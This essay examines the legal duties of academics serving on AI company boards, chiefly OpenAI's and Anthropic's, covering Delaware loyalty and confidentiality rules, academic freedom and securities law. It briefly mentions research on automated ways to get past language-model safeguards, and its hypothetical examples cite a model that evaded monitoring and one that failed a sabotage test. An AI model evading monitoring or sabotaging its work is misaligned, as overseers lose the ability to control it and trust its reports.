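# Academics on AI company boards: directors' duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and the freedom to criticise in public

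## Academics in the boardroom and the two roles they hold

A corporation's board of directors has final authority over how the corporation runs. Most directors of large companies come from business, finance or law. OpenAI, which makes the artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot ChatGPT, has also appointed people known for studying the harms AI could cause: Helen Toner in 2021, Zico Kolter in 2024 and Paul Christiano in 2026.

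A researcher on AI risk who sits on an AI company's board holds two roles. As a director, the researcher owes legal duties to the corporation, including a duty to keep its non-public information confidential. Such researchers are often also public critics who assess companies by name, and readers expect them to report unwelcome conclusions. Corporate law governs the role of director, while university customs and contracts govern the role of scholar if the researcher is affiliated with a university.

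### What a board does and what directors owe

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law sets the usual pattern. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the corporation or directs the people who do. In practice it hires and fires the chief executive, approves long-term plans and major transactions, and oversees the managers who handle the rest. It acts by majority vote at a meeting, so a single director cannot order the company to do anything. A director who thinks a product is unsafe can vote and try to persuade the others. The board may also delegate much of its power to a committee of directors, which matters a good deal at OpenAI.

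Some companies let non-voting observers attend board meetings. Observers are not directors, and attending does not by itself give them a director's legal duties, but a contract commonly requires them to keep what happens in the meetings confidential.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act for another's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on the state's website, describes two of them, care and loyalty.

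The duty of care requires a director, when making a decision, to inform herself of the facts that matter and read critically what management gives her. Suppose managers ask the board to approve a new AI model and supply a short summary of its safety tests, one of which the model failed. A director who votes yes without opening the summary has not taken care. She may still face no penalty, because Delaware courts generally intervene only for gross negligence, and a company's charter can free its directors from paying damages for careless decisions.

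The duty of loyalty requires a director to put the corporation's interests ahead of her own and those of third parties. *The Delaware Way* gives profiting from confidential corporate information as an example of disloyalty. A director would do this if she learned at a board meeting that the company was about to sign a large contract with a small chip supplier, and bought the supplier's shares before the news was out. No charter can shield her from damages for disloyalty, so loyalty is the duty that carries the greater personal risk for an academic considering a board seat.

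Directors owe a duty of loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, not to the chief executive, so a director who votes to dismiss the chief executive may be acting loyally. According to *The Delaware Way*, the duty also includes a broad requirement to refrain from conduct that injures the corporation. That requirement is not limited to personal gain, and it might apply to a critical newspaper article or research paper.

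Courts otherwise will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it. This is called the business judgment rule, and it normally protects a board that delays a lucrative product over safety doubts as much as a board that rushes one out.

### Whom directors serve, and who can sue them

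The answer depends on the legal form of the corporation.

In an ordinary for-profit corporation, directors serve the corporation and its stockholders. They have wide discretion over how to seek profit, provided they don't break the law, but they consider ethics as part of judging what is best for the stockholders. Stockholders can sue directors who breach their duties, usually in the corporation's name. Customers, neighbours and people worried about AI cannot sue on that ground.

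A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with stockholders, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate (*§ 365. Duties of directors*, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, 2024). This is not a legal duty to the public, because the same section, in Justia's 2018 copy, provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth (Justia, *§ 367. Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a)*, 2023).

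A charitable nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve the corporation and its charitable purpose, and the state attorney general usually enforces their duties on behalf of the public. State law may also let a few insiders sue, such as fellow directors. An ordinary citizen who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose can complain to the attorney general but generally cannot sue the board. The Delaware Code applies its rules on how boards work to corporations without stock, including nonprofits, unless the corporation's certificate provides otherwise.

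So the wider the group a board is supposed to benefit, the fewer people in that group can enforce the duty. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can hold its directors accountable in court for what they do about safety, which is one reason outsiders value directors who might speak up voluntarily.

### OpenAI's present structure

OpenAI combines two of these forms. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and announced its current arrangement on October 28, 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who secured commitments in return. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition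 that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says that others can also remove these directors, though only the Foundation can appoint them.

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole Group was worth about $500 billion. At that valuation, stockholders would need to hold about $10 billion of shares between them to sue over the balancing duty. A stock market listing would lower that threshold to $2 million. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that a listing could come in 2027. If it does, far more people will be able to sue the Group's directors.

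Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. In July 2026, the Foundation appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Kolter and Christiano, the exceptions, vote on the Foundation's board but only observe the Group's. They therefore owe a director's duties to a charity and not to a company with outside investors.

Both also belong to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a Foundation board committee that oversees safety at the Foundation and the Group. O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can halt the release of a new model. On paper, this is more power over a leading AI developer than any outside critic has.

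### The three directors

Helen Toner is a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. She was CSET's director of strategy when OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment to its board on September 8, 2021. The nonprofit's board then governed the entire organisation. A paper she co-wrote for CSET in autumn 2023 caused friction with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. That November, she was one of four directors who voted to remove him, as Rob Wiblin recounts on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Altman returned within days. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations, gives November 29, 2023 as the end of her term. She stayed at Georgetown throughout. Axios (2025), in *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, reported her appointment as CSET's interim head, and CSET's page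 on her now lists her as executive director.

Of the three, Zico Kolter is the closest to a traditional academic. He is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its machine learning department. OpenAI (2024) announced on August 8, 2024 that he was joining the board, and he now chairs the SSC. He studies how AI systems fail. In 2023 his team developed automated ways to get past the safeguards on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, so his research is directly relevant to the products his committee oversees. When he joined the board, he was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security start-up. Carnegie Mellon showed no public unease about the new post and published its own announcement, which quoted Kolter on the "amazing work being done at OpenAI".

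Paul Christiano, who is not a professor, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed there to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, and will step aside there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), dated September 9, he said he was joining for the chance to reduce a risk he considers acute.

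Calling all three "academics" is therefore slightly loose. Each had earned a reputation for independent judgement about AI risk before taking a board seat, but they differ in who backs them when they speak.

### Academic freedom and its limits

Academic freedom is the freedom of scholars to research, publish and teach without punishment from the institution that employs them. The standard American text is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed on with an association of colleges. It covers research, publication and classroom teaching. Under the statement, a university also should not censor or punish professors for views they express in public as ordinary citizens.

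Professors who use that last freedom should be accurate, show restraint, respect other people's opinions and make clear that they are not speaking for the university. But under comments that the AAUP adopted in 1970, a university may not dismiss a scholar for an opinion expressed as a citizen unless the opinion clearly demonstrates unfitness for the job. According to the comments, such speech rarely bears on fitness. A computer scientist may keep her post after calling a company reckless in a newspaper, even if the article embarrasses the university or costs it a donation.

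The text's definition of "teacher" also includes researchers at academic institutions who do no teaching, so on its face it covers Toner's work at CSET as well as Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon. It does not cover Christiano, whose posts are in government and nonprofit research.

The statement is not a law either. It gains force when a university adopts it, as the University of New Mexico does by printing it in the faculty handbook. According to Inside Higher Ed, many colleges have ignored parts of it, although it is now considered the definitive text. The First Amendment restrains government, so it gives scholars at public universities some further protection. Georgetown and Carnegie Mellon are private, so their scholars depend mainly on what each university has promised them.

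An AI company has made no such promise. The 1940 statement limits what a university may do to its own staff, and the company is not a party to it. The First Amendment does not restrain a private company either. Delaware law gives directors nothing like the protection of tenure. By default, the Delaware Code lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause. The university's approval of the board seat does not change any of this. The 1940 statement does not mention outside directorships, and its closest provision is that research for money should be based on an understanding with the university.

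Suppose a professor learns at a board meeting that a model has failed a safety test, and she describes the failure in an article. Her university may have no grounds to discipline her, but the company can still treat the article as a breach of duties she accepted when she joined the board. Academic freedom gives her no defence against that claim, because that freedom was not the company's to grant. The duties bind her personally, so they also apply when she is teaching.

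OpenAI has cited independence as a reason for such appointments. The OpenAI Foundation described Christiano as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate", and wrote that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. But the public hears much less than the people in a board meeting do. Kolter, for example, cited confidentiality when he declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release. How much can a researcher still tell the public about an AI company, or about the dangers of AI in general, after agreeing to help govern one?

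## Loyalty on a for-profit board: when public criticism is a breach

Delaware's duty of loyalty requires directors to refrain from conduct that injures the corporation. Delaware judges do not read this literally. If they did, a director could say almost nothing unwelcome in public, because an article that drove away one customer would injure the company. Judges decide what to allow based on what the director does, whom she speaks to and what damage she could foresee.

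The law treats disagreement, public criticism and acting to harm the company differently, but people in a boardroom quarrel tend to confuse them. A director disagrees when she argues against a proposal at a board meeting and votes no, which is part of her job. She criticises in public when she tells people outside the board that the company has got something wrong. She acts to harm the company when she takes a step that is likely to damage it, such as persuading a lender to pull out. Because she can do this with words alone, it is easy to confuse with criticism.

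### Shocking Technologies v. Michael

The difference decided a case about Shocking Technologies, a San Jose company that was developing polymers to protect electronic devices from electrostatic discharge. Its revenue in 2011 was less than $300,000. One of its directors, Simon Michael, ran a fund that had been investing in the company since 2007. Investors in the later share issues, including his fund, had supplied about 60% of the company's capital but could choose only one of its six directors, and that was Michael.

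In the summer of 2011 the founder and chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, asked the board for 1.25 million stock options, twice his previous award, although the company had hardly any sales. Michael wanted to tie the options to performance and to give the later investors a second board seat. Two other directors sided with Kosowsky, and one of them sent Michael an email full of profanities. Michael concluded that Kosowsky controlled them both.

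The company was also running out of cash. Michael told a fellow investor that his "big Stick" approach was to make Kosowsky choose between conceding the board seat and risking the company's failure. The company eventually sued Michael in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes. In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, Noble (2012) had to decide which parts of his campaign had been disloyal.

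At first, Michael made his criticisms openly. He called a special stockholders' meeting for November 28, 2011, and told the other stockholders that Kosowsky dominated the board, that the later investors had too few seats, that nobody held management to account and that the company was alienating partners it needed. The company disputed much of this, and Noble accepted that Michael may have been wrong, but he found no breach. Stockholders and directors may try to change who sits on a board and how it behaves, and Noble thought courts were "ill-equipped to referee" such debates.

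Michael's private dealings with Littelfuse, a maker of surge-suppression products, were another matter. Littelfuse held warrants, rights to buy shares on fixed terms. If it used them before they expired on December 5, Shocking would receive $3 million, and the company had no other plan for raising the money. Michael repeatedly told Littelfuse's representative, Paul Dickinson, that Littelfuse had the leverage to get better terms, perhaps including a board seat, and he also told him that no other investor was likely to come forward. People around the company thought two well-known investors were still considering it, so the news that no one else was likely to invest was valuable to anyone negotiating with Shocking. Michael knew it only because he was a director.

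Noble found Michael disloyal because he had tried to cut off money that the company needed to survive and had given confidential information to a party whose interests were then opposed to the company's. The judge held that such a disclosure was a breach in itself. Michael argued that he was accepting short-term harm for a long-term benefit. The judge agreed that a loyal director may sometimes do that and admitted that he could not say exactly where the limit is, but he thought that risking the company's collapse went well beyond it.

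Michael nevertheless paid no damages, because his plan had failed. Littelfuse exercised its warrants on time and invested another $10 million in April 2012. Shocking considered the terms worse than it would otherwise have got, but Noble found that by then Littelfuse had worked out for itself how desperate Shocking was. Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, because Michael had believed he had good reasons and because a board majority could use the threat of fees to frighten an inconvenient director into silence.

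On May 29, 2015, the Court of Chancery vacated the judgment under its Rule 60. *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015), a note published that week by the law firm Fox Rothschild, describes the rule as letting a party ask for this in the "interests of justice" after events beyond its control. The opinion is therefore not binding, and lawyers can use it only as an example of how one experienced judge reasoned. The older decisions he relied on, some of them from Delaware's Supreme Court, are unaffected. Under those decisions, a director may not act against the corporation's interests even if he is also a stockholder.

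### Whether harm makes criticism disloyal

A board that wants a critical director to keep quiet has a simple argument available:

1. Directors must serve the company.
2. Public criticism by a director harms the company.
3. So public criticism by a director is disloyal.

The first premise is true, provided that "the company" means the corporation and not the people running it. Noble himself said that criticism of what a board majority has done is not necessarily criticism of the corporation or its mission, and that the majority "may not muzzle" a colleague because it dislikes her opinions. A director who says that the chief executive is taking foolish risks may serve the company better than the directors who support him.

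The second premise is often true in the short run. Littelfuse had been thinking of investing a further $10 million to $15 million in December 2011. Dickinson dropped the idea after the stockholders' meeting because the open fighting on the board had put him off, not because Michael's arguments had convinced him. So Michael's criticism may well have cost a nearly penniless company more than the $3 million he was trying to block in private.

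An action that harms a company at first can benefit it later. The New England grocery chain Market Basket, which has ninety stores and more than 30,000 employees, is an extreme example. In 2014 a new board majority dismissed its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, and he led a walkout by employees and a boycott by customers. Laster (2026), in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, recounts that the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. It then benefited, because the episode made people more loyal to the brand. A public warning about an AI model might have a similar but less dramatic effect. It could delay a profitable release but prevent an accident that would have cost the company far more.

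But almost any critic can claim that her criticism will eventually benefit the company, and a court cannot wait ten years to find out whether it does. Noble therefore looked at what a director could foresee when he acted. On that approach, Market Basket's later success would not excuse a director who had nearly bankrupted it. A critic who gave a moderate, well-founded warning also would not be disloyal just because it happened to trigger a panic.

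The conclusion fails even when criticism harms the company. The company told Noble that Michael's conduct at the stockholders' meeting had lost it investment. Noble accepted that dissension probably discourages investors and called this an unfortunate consequence of the debate, but he still did not treat the speech as a breach. If every foreseeable loss made criticism disloyal, he would have had to find a breach. So although his opinion repeats the old formula that directors must absolutely refrain from harming the corporation, he cannot have been applying it literally.

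The company may not have to show that the director acted in bad faith or for personal gain. Loyalty cases typically concern self-dealing or a lack of good faith, as Haas observes in *Delaware Court Finds Dissident Director Breached Duty of Loyalty*, a corporate lawyer's commentary written before the court vacated the decision. Michael did not fit this pattern well, because he had not dealt with the company on his own account and said that he meant to improve it. Noble thought his motives were mixed, but added that even purely unselfish ones might not have cleared him. Haas places the decision among a small number in which Delaware courts have held that a director can breach the duty of loyalty without intending to.

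That should worry a researcher who joins a board to reduce the risks of AI. She may have no shares, no rival business and no wish to be chief executive, and these facts would help her in court. But she could still lose, because a director can breach the duty of loyalty while sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe.

Delaware courts presume that directors act loyally, so a company suing a director over something she said in public would bear the burden of proof. On Noble's reasoning, it would have to prove more than lost business. It would have a strong case if she had used confidential information to help someone negotiating against it. Otherwise, it would probably have to show that she took steps she could foresee would seriously damage it, out of proportion to any benefit it might get from them. Selfish motives would strengthen the company's case, but it could perhaps win without them.

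Suppose a director of an AI company, relying on published research, writes in a newspaper that the whole industry, including her own company, releases models before anyone understands them. Her article may make some customers hesitate, but it looks much like Michael's speech to the stockholders. Now suppose she rings a bank that is about to finance a data centre and tells it that no other lender is interested. Her fears about AI would not excuse this, just as Michael's views on corporate governance did not excuse him when he did almost exactly the same thing with Littelfuse.

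A director who calls on customers to boycott the company's models until an outside auditor has examined them is a harder case. She reveals nothing secret and may sincerely believe that the audit would save the company from disaster. But a boycott puts pressure on the company by depriving it of revenue, whereas any loss from the newspaper article is a side effect. A judge who followed Noble would probably treat the boycott more severely.

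Even the newspaper article carries some risk, because Michael was speaking to stockholders, who elect directors and have an obvious interest in hearing that the board is failing. Noble wrote that a dissenting director has "significant freedom" to challenge the majority's decisions and share her concerns with other stockholders, but he did not discuss the press. Michael also represented a large investment, and Noble was partly protecting stockholders' right to campaign over who governs their company. A professor who owns no shares cannot rely on that right to the same extent.

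### A press campaign against the board

Market Basket's second crisis did involve the press. Demoulas had returned as chief executive after he and his three sisters bought out their cousins in 2014. The sisters later grew unhappy with how he ran the company and used their combined voting majority to bring in three outside directors. In spring 2025 those directors heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout and boycott. They suspended him and some of his team while a law firm investigated.

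According to Laster, Demoulas responded with a social media campaign, run through intermediaries, that ridiculed the three directors and his sisters. Its website published their personal contact details, and death threats followed. He also ran a public relations campaign against them. The social media account promoted a *Boston Globe* opinion article that called for a customer boycott. After mediation failed, the directors dismissed him and asked the Court of Chancery to confirm that they had acted validly.

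They won, but the court was deciding whether the directors had acted properly in suspending and dismissing a chief executive, not whether the campaign was disloyal. Laster found that they had acted in good faith and that the business judgment rule protected them, even though Demoulas was good at running the stores. The campaign began after the suspension, so it cannot have been the reason for it. Laster describes the campaign as an escalation of a conflict that the directors had sensibly tried to prevent.

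The case is therefore a weak precedent for treating an article by a director as a breach. Publishing people's contact details is very different from publishing an argument about safety, and the campaigner was the chief executive, whom a board can dismiss, whereas ordinarily only the stockholders can remove a director. The case does show that a board can act against a critic who is also a manager without proving disloyalty. The three directors needed only to have judged, carefully and in good faith, that Demoulas was bad for the company.

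A board can get a similar result by not renominating a critical director when her term ends, though Delaware law limits this in at least one way. Haas describes *Sherwood v. Chan Tze Ngon* (2011), in which a company dropped a dissident director from its list of candidates and suggested to stockholders that his disruptive behaviour was the only reason. He sued, and the court found that he had a plausible claim that the company had misled them. The judge thought that stockholders might see a real difference between a director who is merely belligerent and one who argues tactlessly for a policy, and wrote that directors must be able to "register effective dissent". A board should therefore be careful about telling stockholders that it dropped a director for her behaviour if it really objected to her views.

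### Whether a public benefit corporation gives its directors more room

Some leading AI companies are public benefit corporations, a form that might seem to help a director who speaks out about safety. Section 362 of Delaware's corporation law requires such a company to name at least one public benefit in its founding certificate. Section 365 requires the board to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and of those the company affects.

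The rule gives boards wide discretion. Under section 365, directors who balance the three interests satisfy their duties if they are informed, have no conflicting interest and make a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Very few decisions fail that test. A board could hold back a model for a year because it might help someone make a weapon, or release it on the same evidence. Stockholders who lost money from the delay, or directors who had voted against the release, would find it equally hard to show that the decision broke the law.

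Those directors could not ordinarily sue over the balance, because a suit requires a minimum shareholding and a board seat does not count towards it. But Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, so a director can press for a frank report. The law does not require the company to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws do.

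The rule gives a director who criticises the company in public some help against the second premise of the board's argument. When a company's certificate commits it to a public benefit, a director who says that the company is neglecting that benefit can argue that she is defending one of its stated purposes. This argument fits Noble's distinction between criticising a majority and criticising the corporation's mission. It is also a more direct reply than she would have in an ordinary corporation, where she would have to show that safety serves the stockholders in the long run.

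However, the balancing rule expands the reasons a director can give for speaking more than it expands what she may safely say. It governs how the board manages the company, and a director writing in a newspaper is not managing it. The board acts by majority vote, and nothing in the rule authorises a director who loses a vote to balance the interests herself and pursue the result by other means. The rule also contains no exception for confidential information, and it still requires the board to weigh the stockholders' financial interests.

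### Anthropic's directors and its trust

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and competes with OpenAI, supplements this law with an unusual governance structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, defines the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To help keep the company to this purpose, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but generally allows the trust to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

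Trustees and directors are different people with different jobs. On October 21, 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees and one vacancy:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve
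- Christopher Stubbs, a professor at Harvard.

The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from October 7, named six directors. Co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei held the seats elected by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi held one elected by investors with preferred stock. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan held three of the trust's four seats, and the fourth was empty. None of the six directors was a professor. Anthropic has put its academics on the trust instead.

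Joining Anthropic's trust does not give a trustee a vote on the board or a director's duty of loyalty to the company. A trustee's duties depend largely on the trust's own terms. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported on October 22 that Anthropic had not disclosed those terms, although the trust can appoint most of the board and block important decisions. At that point, outsiders could not tell whether a trustee was free to criticise the company in public.

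Independence from management has not so far given Anthropic's trustees a separate public voice. Anthropic (2026) said in July, when Bernanke joined, that trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in it. Yet The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs declined to comment on his appointment and directed all inquiries to Anthropic. New appointees often leave announcements to a press office, so this refusal proves little about what he would do in a dispute. Referring questions to the company is still an odd arrangement for a body that is supposed to check it, and Stubbs remains an active member of Harvard's faculty.

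The trust might protect outspoken directors more than outspoken trustees. If a director elected by the trust criticised Anthropic in public, management could not simply arrange for stockholders to vote her out, because the trust decides whether she stays. This protects her as long as the trustees support her and keep their power. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

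Once most of the founders and their special voting stock are gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders remove directors on such a staggered board only for cause. A director they elected could then be more secure in the middle of a term than she is now, and would be most at risk of losing her seat near its end.

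### What changes when the company's shares are on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was still private in the summer of 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that it would go public when that made sense, in remarks that Euronext carried after Anthropic's first confidential filing.

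The most immediate change is that more stockholders can sue over the balancing rule. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, as Kahn notes, which puts the 2% threshold at about $19 billion of shares. Now that the company is listed, stockholders together need only $2 million of shares. A critic's public complaint that the board has neglected the company's stated purpose is therefore more likely to reach someone who can sue, and the board has more reason to be nervous about it.

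A listed company also has many stockholders, and they change constantly. Michael could send his presentation to every stockholder of Shocking Technologies without the public seeing it, but a director of a listed company more or less has to speak in public to reach all of its stockholders. This strengthens the case for treating a newspaper article as part of the stockholder debate that Noble protected, although he was not considering a listed company and did not extend the protection that far.

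Federal securities law, by contrast, makes careless public comments riskier. It concerns information that is non-public and material, where "material" means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A director's opinion about AI risk based on published research is not secret and is usually not material. News that the company's next flagship model has failed a safety test and will be released six months late could well be both non-public and material.

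Regulation FD, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, forbids selective disclosure. When a listed company, or a senior official speaking for it, gives material information to investment professionals or to stockholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure is intentional and promptly if it is unintentional. Directors count as senior officials under the rule. A director who mentions the failed test to a fund manager after a lecture could oblige the company to make an announcement within a day.

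Under Regulation FD, a director who leaks in breach of her duty of confidence is not treated as speaking for the company. The leak therefore does not put the company in breach of the rule, but she is still answerable for it. The rule also does not cover disclosures to journalists, who are not among the recipients it lists, but that does not permit a director to reveal what the board has told her in confidence.

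Insider trading law bars her personally from buying or selling the company's shares while she knows something material that the public does not. She may also be liable for tipping, which means passing the information on to someone who trades on it. The Supreme Court limited that liability in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). A former officer of an insurance group had told Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst, that the group had fraudulently inflated its assets. Dirks investigated and talked to clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Court held that the officer had not breached his duty by telling Dirks, because he wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing for himself, so Dirks was not liable either.

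A director who reveals a safety failure purely to warn the public would have a similar defence to a charge of tipping. But on Noble's reasoning, her good motives would not be enough to defeat the company's own claim that she broke her duty of loyalty. The personal benefit required for tipping can also be quite small. The Court has since confirmed that giving the information as a gift to a relative or friend who trades on it is sufficient, so an academic who confides in a friend who invests in shares is taking a serious risk.

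When a company prepares to sell shares to the public, its directors have a strong reason to insist on candour. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading, investors can sue everyone who was a director when it took effect. A director's main defence is that she investigated reasonably and believed the statement. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger. A researcher on the board who agreed with him would have had a legal reason to press for stronger language before the filing, and the company would have published any warning she secured under its own name.

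If OpenAI's business lists its shares, its directors will face all of these rules. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano only observe the business's board and owe their duties as directors to a nonprofit with a charitable mission, but the insider trading rules would still apply to them. Those rules cover anyone who receives material information under a duty of confidence, so before talking about the company's models, each of them would have to consider whether what he planned to say was already public.

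## Confidentiality: what a director knows and what a director thinks

A director's duty of confidentiality is wider than insider trading law, which covers only information that would matter to an investor. The duty forbids her to disclose or misuse any non-public information she gained as a director. In *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors*, a paper on nonprofit boards, Scovell (2006) counts managers' presentations, the opinions of hired experts and whatever fellow directors say in a meeting as confidential. She adds that the duty does not oblige a director to agree with the board, either privately or in public.

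The duty therefore restricts what a director passes on, not what she thinks. Most directors find this easy enough to accept. It is harder for a scientist who joined the board because of her opinions about AI, since the board papers are likely to change them.

### What Delaware courts have left open

No Delaware statute spells out a director's duty of confidentiality. Klein and Granata (2013), writing on the legal site JD Supra, say that lawyers generally accept it as part of the duty of loyalty, but that nobody has clearly settled its exact scope or what counts as confidential. Practical Law's *Board Confidentiality and Communications* (2021) still described the duty as not well defined.

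A director has an almost unlimited right to see the company's records because she needs them to oversee the company. She receives them for the company's benefit, so she breaches her duty of loyalty if she uses them to harm it. Delaware judges have often repeated an old rule that makes an exception for information that is already general knowledge.

It is less clear whether a director breaches the duty if she gains nothing. The law firm Akin Gump describes the rule as barring directors from misusing or disclosing confidential information to further their private interests rather than the corporation's. Read narrowly, that would not cover a researcher who revealed a danger purely to protect the public. In 2006, Scovell had found no case about a director who revealed information without benefiting herself or another organisation. The Shocking Technologies case came later, but that director had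 an investment to protect and was helping someone negotiating against the company. Akin Gump also warns that a court will judge a leak with hindsight, even if the director sincerely thought it served the company.

Some handbooks avoid the uncertainty by telling directors to keep quiet about everything the company has not made public. In *Director Confidentiality*, Moscow (2011) thinks there is little legal authority for such an absolute rule. He points out that many disclosures do not harm the company, and that the company has openly or tacitly agreed to others.

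A recent ruling concerns a director who shared confidential board material with allies who believed that his colleagues had done wrong. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, completed its $8 billion takeover of Grail, which was developing a cancer test, without approval from European regulators, who later fined it €432 million. Companies controlled by the investor Carl Icahn held about 1.4% of Illumina's shares. They nominated Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company, for the board, and stockholders elected him in May 2023. Teno gave Icahn's side the confidential material, including legal advice, and they used it in a lawsuit that accused other directors of breaching their duties. They filed the complaint under seal, so the public could not read it.

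Fioravanti (2024), in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al.*, struck out the leaked passages anyway. He acknowledged that the Court of Chancery "has not developed a bright-line rule" on what a director may do with such material. But its judges let a director share it with a stockholder who has the power to appoint him, or whose affairs he controls or manages as a fiduciary. Teno had neither relationship with Icahn's companies. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing its confidential information.

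The ruling concerned the complaint, not whether Teno owed damages, and much of the argument was about lawyers' advice, which the law protects especially strongly. Still, if a director may not give such material to an allied stockholder for a sealed lawsuit, she probably has no more freedom to give it to a newspaper.

Companies fill the gaps with their own policies. *Boardroom Confidentiality Under Focus* (Katz and McIntosh, 2014) recommends a policy that covers all non-public information directors obtain through their position and still binds them after they leave. Katz and McIntosh write as lawyers who advise boards, but judges also take such policies seriously. In a 2005 dispute over Walt Disney's records, the judge kept directors' private communications confidential partly because Disney's board had adopted a written policy, which he thought deserved "significant weight". A researcher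 considering a board seat should therefore first read the company's policy and any secrecy agreement it wants her to sign.

### Five kinds of statement

Because of these gaps, nobody can list exactly what a director may say. The table gives the likely rule for five kinds of statement an academic director of an AI company might make, with invented examples.

| Kind of statement | Example | Likely rule |
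|---|---|---|
| Public fact | "The company has published tests in which its model evaded monitoring." | Allowed |
| General scientific opinion | "Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe." | Allowed |
| Opinion shaped by board information | "I am more worried about these models than I was a year ago." | Uncertain; it depends on what listeners can infer |
| Content of deliberations | "Three of us wanted to delay the launch." | Forbidden, unless the board or the law permits it |
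| Non-public technical or safety finding | "The next model failed its sabotage test." | Forbidden, unless the company or the law permits it |

"Allowed" here means that the statement does not breach confidentiality. A director could still be disloyal, for example by using public facts to sabotage the company's financing.

A director may repeat public information and criticise the company based on it. Scovell discusses a 2006 proposal by a committee of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that would have let its directors disagree with its policies but not criticise its board or staff. The ACLU withdrew the proposal after heavy criticism. In Scovell's view, criticism of a board's public position is an opinion based on public information, so the duty of confidentiality does not cover it.

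A director can reveal confidential information by confirming something that has already been reported. If a newspaper reports, from an anonymous source, that a model has failed a test, readers do not know whether the report is true. A director who replies "that's right" tells them that it is.

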